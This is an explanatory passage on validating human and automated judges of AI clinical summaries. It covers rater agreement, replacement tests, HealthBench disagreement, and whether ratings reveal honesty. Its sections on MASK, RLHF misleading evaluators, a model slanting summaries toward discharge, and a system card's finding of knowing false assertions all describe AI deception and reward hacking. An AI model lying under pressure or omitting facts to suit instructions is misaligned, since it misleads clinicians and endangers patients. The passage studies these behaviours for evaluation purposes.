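The test can give badly wrong results when errors are rare. Suppose three physicians agree that 6 of 100 claims are fabrications and the other 94 are supported, and the judge is a program that labels every claim as supported. Each physician does better than the program on the 6 fabrications and ties with it on the other 94 claims. With a margin of 0.2, *t* is −5.9, so the program, which finds none of the fabrications, beats all three physicians under the test.

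Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for unbalanced labels. An evaluator can also use a smaller margin and test the judge on a sample with many more errors, for example by including summaries with planted errors.

A harder limitation to fix is that a judge loses credit for finding a real fabrication that all three physicians overlooked. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like these, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer.

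#### A version for raters who label different items

The original test suits a small team in which everyone labels every item. In many larger projects, as in VeriFact, different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to this situation.

The software repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, with three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for those labels, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the samples give enough confidence that replacement doesn't increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by more than 10%.

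Because alpha corrects for chance, this version detects the program that labels everything as supported. In the example with three physicians who agree perfectly, replacing one with the program lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which consisted of clinical summaries. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a hospital can't assume a judge that works for news articles will work for its records. About 100 items were often enough, but tasks with only two labels need more.

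The result means little if the human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The radiologists who rated the correctness of AI impressions had an alpha of 0.03, which is too low for the test. This version of the test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the human raters.

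### When more than one label is defensible

Both tests treat each rater's label as the only one that rater would accept. Suppose ten clinicians judge the claim that vitamin D is "unchanged", and all consider both "reasonable inference" and "questionable inference" defensible. The form allows only one label, so six choose "questionable" and four choose "reasonable". A judge that answers "reasonable" is counted wrong by majority vote, although every clinician would have accepted its answer. On another claim, the same split could come from clinicians who firmly reject each other's label. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which situation occurred.

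*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. The evaluator can then compare the judge with the share of raters who would accept each label. In a study of 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen this way.

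An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes an example in which five models judged whether online comments were toxic. The human raters had marked only one label each, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the usual method picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same decision as the humans on 55% of comments, although Mistral Small did so on 84%. When they assumed 20% or less, it picked the best model. Evaluators can't know how much the choice of method matters for their own task until they ask raters which labels they would accept.

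A simpler option is to add a label for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with such a label was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

Under either method, plain mistakes should still count as mistakes. If the administration record shows that nobody gave a drug, a rater who accepts "given" has misread the record, and counting that answer as defensible would let the judge make the same mistake. The evaluator should look up such facts first and allow several answers only where the record is consistent with more than one.

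### Consistency and shared blind spots

An automated judge doesn't get tired, and it can rate every summary itself, so differences in strictness between raters can't distort a comparison of products. But its ratings can change between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models' scores varied so much across runs that they were almost arbitrary in the worst cases. Taking the median of several runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time, so seven runs of one model are much less useful than seven independent raters.

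An automated judge can also search far more text than a physician has time to read. VeriFact worked best when it searched all the patient's notes, not just those from the current admission. But Llama received at most 50 facts per claim, so a verdict of "not addressed" meant only that those facts didn't address the claim. VeriFact also treats the record as true and doesn't check for omissions.

The most worrying weakness is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. In VeriFact, Llama wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. When the database stored claims from the notes instead of sentences, Llama extracted those too. If it misread an abbreviation, the same mistake could appear in both the summary and the claims from the notes that seemed to support it.

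The PDSQI-9 study tested for a related problem, the tendency of models to favour their own writing. It found no significant difference in how well GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B agreed with physicians, whichever model had written the summary. GPT-4o rated its own summaries more harshly than Mixtral did. This is reassuring about favouritism, but a model that rates its own writing harshly can still misread an abbreviation when writing a summary and misread it again when judging that summary.

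Using a judge from a different developer should help, although models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same errors. The evaluator should also test the judge on summaries from the model the hospital plans to use, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

### Three ways to use a judge

A judge can reasonably replace physicians for routine comparisons of qualities such as organization and brevity if it has passed a replacement test on similar summaries and the physicians agreed reasonably well with each other. For fabrications and critical omissions, the evaluator also needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity with planted errors, then use them to correct the measured error rate, as for a human rater. Current models are much stronger than the judges in these clinical studies and may do much better, but a hospital should confirm this on its own records.

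If a hospital can afford only one or two physicians per summary, an automated judge can serve as an additional rater. The physicians should submit their labels before seeing the judge's, or they may simply accept its answers. When the raters disagree about whether a claim is fabricated, someone should check the passages each side cites rather than take a majority vote, because two raters may have missed a passage that the third found.

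Using the judge to select items for physicians saves the most time when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fabrications, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95. It would flag 15 of the fabrications and 49 correct claims, so physicians would check 64 claims instead of 1,000.

The other five fabrications are among the 936 claims that nobody checks. If the physicians also check a random 100 of those, they will probably find none of the five. They would have to check about 420 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting errors is an easier way to estimate how many fabrications the judge misses. Physicians should still check every claim about allergies, drugs and other high-risk matters, whether or not the judge has flagged it.

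## What human ratings can show about a model's honesty

Even if physicians correctly identify fabrications in 5% of a model's summaries, their ratings don't show that the model is dishonest. To be dishonest, the model must have represented the truth while writing something else, and it must have intended readers to believe the falsehood. Physicians can't observe either by comparing a summary with a record.

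In the transfer calls to Vanderbilt, GPT-4o listed drugs as given when the referring doctor had only considered them. The raters would have given such a summary the same score whether GPT-4o had misread the conversation or had internally represented a drug as not given and still written that it was.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Accuracy depends on whether the belief itself is true or false, and a model can lie or be honest in either case.

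| | The model represents the truth | The model represents a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| It states what it represents | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| It states something else | Lie | Lie that may happen to be true |

A rater can't tell an honest mistake from a lie, or detect a lie that happens to be true. For example, a model might misread a dose of 50 mg as 5 mg, then exaggerate it to 50 mg.

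### A misleading summary without a false sentence

A summary can mislead even when the record supports every sentence in it. For example, a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. Her first troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is normal, but a second one three hours later is clearly raised. The AI summary omits the second result: "ECG normal. Troponin normal on arrival. Pain resolved. Patient keen to go home."

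All four claims are in the record, so a claim-by-claim check gives the summary a perfect score. But a doctor starting the next shift would probably think the staff had ruled out a heart attack, and might send the patient home.

A rater looking for omissions should notice that the second result is missing, but the omission doesn't show that the model was dishonest. The hospital's software may have cut the result before the model received the record. The model may have received the result and treated it as unimportant. Or it may have represented the result as raised and left it out because its instructions favoured quick discharges. The summary is dishonest only in the last case, but raters would report the same critical omission in all three.

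### Asking separately and changing the incentive

To narrow down the explanations, the evaluator can give the model the same input in a new conversation and ask for the latest troponin result, preferably several times. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question when the model has no incentive to lie, and treats a consistent answer as the model's "default belief". If the model answers "raised" every time, the software didn't cut the result from the input and the model can read it.

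If a model can report a test result when asked about it directly, that still doesn't prove that it represented the result while writing the summary, because the question draws attention to one line of the record. A tired resident who forgot to mention a troponin result could also find it when asked.

Changing the incentive provides better evidence. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 records that each contain one result against discharge and a comparable one in favour. The model summarizes each record twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a note that the ward urgently needs beds. The invented results are:

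| Number of records out of 100 | Neutral instructions | Note about beds |
|---|---|---|
| Summary omits the result against discharge | 8 | 35 |
| Summary omits the result in favour | 9 | 10 |
| Model reports the result against discharge correctly when asked separately | 97 | 96 |

The 8 omissions under neutral instructions look like ordinary mistakes. Carelessness is a poor explanation for the increase to 35, because the model did not become more likely to omit results that favoured discharge. If the note had just led to shorter summaries, both kinds of omission should have increased.

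The note must not give the model a reason to change its view of the facts. If it mentioned that the laboratory's troponin tests were unreliable that day, the model could leave out the raised result because it sincerely doubted it. *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that role-play prompts may similarly cause a model to sincerely adopt a false belief.

Asking "Are you sure?" in the original conversation is a weaker test, because a model may stand by its summary while representing part of it as false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured models' belief that their own answers were true separately from their confidence in defending them. When researchers explicitly asked for incorrect content, the models' average belief in their deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their confidence in defending them was between 0.21 and 0.52.

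### The MASK benchmark

MASK applies the same two ideas to more than 1,500 situations that people wrote to tempt a model to lie. For each one, the procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers choose a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. They give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
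3. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the proposition three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions.
4. An automated judge works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

If the model's neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records no belief and does not count the model as lying. It puts evasive answers in a separate category and does not count them as lies either.

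Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now outdated. Among the ten for which they list rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Some of the second correlation may come from the scoring. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, and a model without a consistent belief can't count as lying. Smaller models may have looked more honest partly because they had fewer consistent beliefs to contradict.

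The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that refused to answer anything would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, although no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. A summary tool that evaded every difficult question would count as honest but be useless to a hospital.

Ren and colleagues checked the automated pipeline against their own labels for 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the pipeline's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This agreement is high enough to show that the models often contradicted themselves, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

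MASK is designed to measure only false statements, so the summary with the missing troponin would pass. One of its six types of scenario resembles summarizing a record. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it as a prompt that privately supplies some facts and encourages the model to give the user a false account. MASK does not include separate questions about the model's beliefs in this scenario, because the facts are already in the prompt. That is reasonable for a short prompt, but a fact's presence in a 200,000-word chart is weak evidence that the model noticed it.

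### Honesty tests since MASK

Researchers still use MASK, and models still lie under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a MASK experiment in which about 83% yielded to pressure. It also reports that larger models and stronger reasoning did not guarantee honesty.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of Anthropic's reports, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty on MASK, the same as the best earlier Claude models. If Anthropic calculated this score the same way as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the lie rate has fallen from about 27% for that model to under 5%.

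Some of this progress may not reflect greater honesty, though. Two-thirds of MASK's examples are public, so developers can train on them or on similar ones. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) included some MASK examples in its training data and tested on others. One version of its method gave a model low lie rates, which alone would look like an improvement, but the rates were low because the model often failed to answer the question it was asked. In 32% of its responses under pressure, it never finished reasoning, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had invented.

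The same paper argues that whether a model should write disinformation at a user's request is a question of harm, not of honesty towards the user. Similarly, if a doctor knowingly asks for a one-sided case for discharge, the model doesn't deceive that doctor by writing it, but the text can deceive the next doctor if it goes into the chart as a neutral summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one new model, gives the clearest recent sign that a model can become more faithful but less honest. Anthropic found the model less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false when it judged them to be low-harm. Physicians rating summaries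 written under neutral instructions might have seen only the improvement.

### Errors that raters share

Human ratings can also be misleading about faithfulness, and the risk depends on whether raters make different mistakes or the same ones. Random mistakes make two models look more alike. False alarms, for example, shrink the ratio between the models' error rates, but they don't favour either model if they are equally common for both.

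Human ratings become less reliable at telling outputs apart as models improve. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how different clinicians' criteria ranked the same AI documentation outputs. The median rank correlation between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments but 0.38 to 0.43 in the last three. Part of the drop may be because scores bunched near the top, leaving smaller differences to rank.

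Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A makes mostly obvious fabrications and model B mostly plausible ones, and ignore false alarms.

| Fabrications | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 16 | 5 |
| Plausible | 4 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 30 |
| Found if a rater catches 60% of both kinds | 12 | 18 |
| Found if a rater catches 90% of the obvious and 30% of the plausible | 16 | 12 |

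In the last row, the model with more fabrications looks more faithful. Adding raters can correct this only if they miss different errors. Three raters who missed errors independently would together find about 19 of A's fabrications and 21 of B's, which ranks the models correctly. If all three overlook the same plausible sentences, the counts stay at 16 for A and 12 for B, and the raters' high agreement makes the wrong ranking look reliable.

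Replacing the physicians with an automated judge can introduce another shared blind spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes "omission blindness" in models that judge clinical notes. Such judges would rank a model that leaves out awkward facts above one that includes them and sometimes gets them wrong.

### Training on fallible ratings

These errors matter even more when developers use the ratings for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training rewards whatever outputs raters approve of, including those with errors the raters don't notice.

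Suppose a record mentions a drug but not its dose. A model summarising the record can say that the dose is missing, or it can fill in the usual dose. If raters mark down the honest summary as unhelpful half the time, but catch the invented dose only 30% of the time, the invented dose gets better ratings. Training on those ratings would then favour inventing doses, even though nobody intended it.

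In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained two small models, both long outdated, to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. For the questions, they tried both a task-specific reward model and one based on general preferences. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

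| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgements that were wrong, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved of the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The evaluators put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

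Researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but later work has considerably weakened that evidence. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The code also left the passages out of the reward models' input entirely. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound correct instead.

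The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. With a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and the passages still cut, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models, so nobody knows how much a corrected version of the training would mislead evaluators. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is in normal RLHF.

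Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because people often can't check long texts. That defense is reasonable for clinical summaries. A reward model without the passage is much like a physician who scores a summary without the patient's record, and the Dutch clinicians who rated discharge summaries didn't have full access to the record. The experiment is poor evidence about RLHF in general, but it is a good warning against training a summarizer on ratings from people who haven't checked the source.

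### How well physicians agree in HealthBench

Expert raters might be less easily misled than hired readers. One large published set of physicians' ratings of AI answers comes from HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark that tests health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria. Of these criteria, 34 form a common set for critical behaviours such as sending a patient to emergency care.

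*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Each judgement was a yes or no on whether a response met one of the 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They answered yes 77% of the time, so two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Kappa is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, which means the physicians agreed only moderately, even with short written criteria.

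Differences in leniency explained 2.4% of the variance in the answers, compared with 14% in the British study of hospital deaths. Narrow yes-or-no questions probably leave less room for raters to differ in strictness. The criterion being judged explained another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgements and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural.

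The 81.8% probably overstates the noise, because the statistical model had no term for the individual case, so the figure also includes real differences between good and bad responses. A kappa of 0.36 implies that two physicians judging the same case share about 36% of the variance. Subtracting the 15.8% for the criteria suggests that about a fifth of all the variance comes from real differences between cases, and about three-fifths from disagreement other than leniency.

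Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when the medical question itself was uncertain (13.4%) or when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Supplying the missing facts may therefore improve agreement more than avoiding medically uncertain questions. However, the effect explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed least on the criteria about hedging, in 19.2% of cases. These criteria come closest to measuring honesty, but a physician can judge only whether an answer's caution suits the medical evidence. A suitably cautious answer may still not match the model's own uncertainty.

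Newer benchmarks have a similar limit because they rate answers, and better agreement on answers can't show what a model represented as true. *HealthBench Professional* uses real tasks from clinicians, including documentation, and has at least three physicians adjudicate the criteria for each task. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers from 23 model runs and found "substantial but non-uniform" agreement. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time on one clinical task and 88% on another.

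### Whether intent matters to the patient

A clinician could reasonably object that if a summary lists a drug that nobody gave, the patient suffers the same harm whether the model misread the call or lied. Even a perfectly honest model is dangerous if it reads charts badly. Faithfulness is also a more practical target than honesty, because an evaluator can check it against documents without having to settle whether a language model has beliefs.

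For deciding whether to use a product, this argument seems right, and an honesty score can't replace a count of serious errors.

Honesty matters more for predicting how a model will behave in untested conditions. If a model misreads drug tables, its error rate should be similar wherever the tables are similar. But a model that slants its summaries to suit whoever wrote its instructions may do well in a pilot with neutral instructions and badly once an administrator adds a line about supporting higher billing codes. The hospital can guard against this without a theory of machine belief. It can rate summaries written under the exact instructions it plans to use, and repeat part of the evaluation whenever someone changes them.

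### What a human-rated study can claim

The table lists claims from the weakest to the strongest, with invented percentages.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Raters flagged fabrications in 12% of the summaries | Independent ratings, the rule for combining them, and agreement on the flagged items |
| About 5% of the summaries contain a fabrication | A check against the source record, and the raters' measured sensitivity and specificity |
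| Model A is more faithful than model B | The same records and blinded raters for both, and planted errors showing that raters don't miss more of one model's typical mistakes |
| The summaries contradict the model's own answers | Consistent answers to neutral questions about the same input, asked in separate conversations |
| The model misleads readers when it has a reason to | Randomly assigned incentives, with errors or omissions that shift in the direction of the incentive while the neutral answers stay the same |
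| The model is honest | Tests of false statements and selective omissions under many kinds of pressure, including some that the developer didn't train on |

Ratings alone can support the first three claims. The next two also need experiments on the model, although physicians can still help decide which omissions would mislead a colleague.

No single study of summaries could establish the last claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that finding no failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. If a model slants no summaries in 100 records under pressure to discharge, its true rate of slanting summaries under that pressure could still be as high as about 3%. The result would also reveal little about how the model responds to pressure to justify a bill or hide a colleague's mistake.
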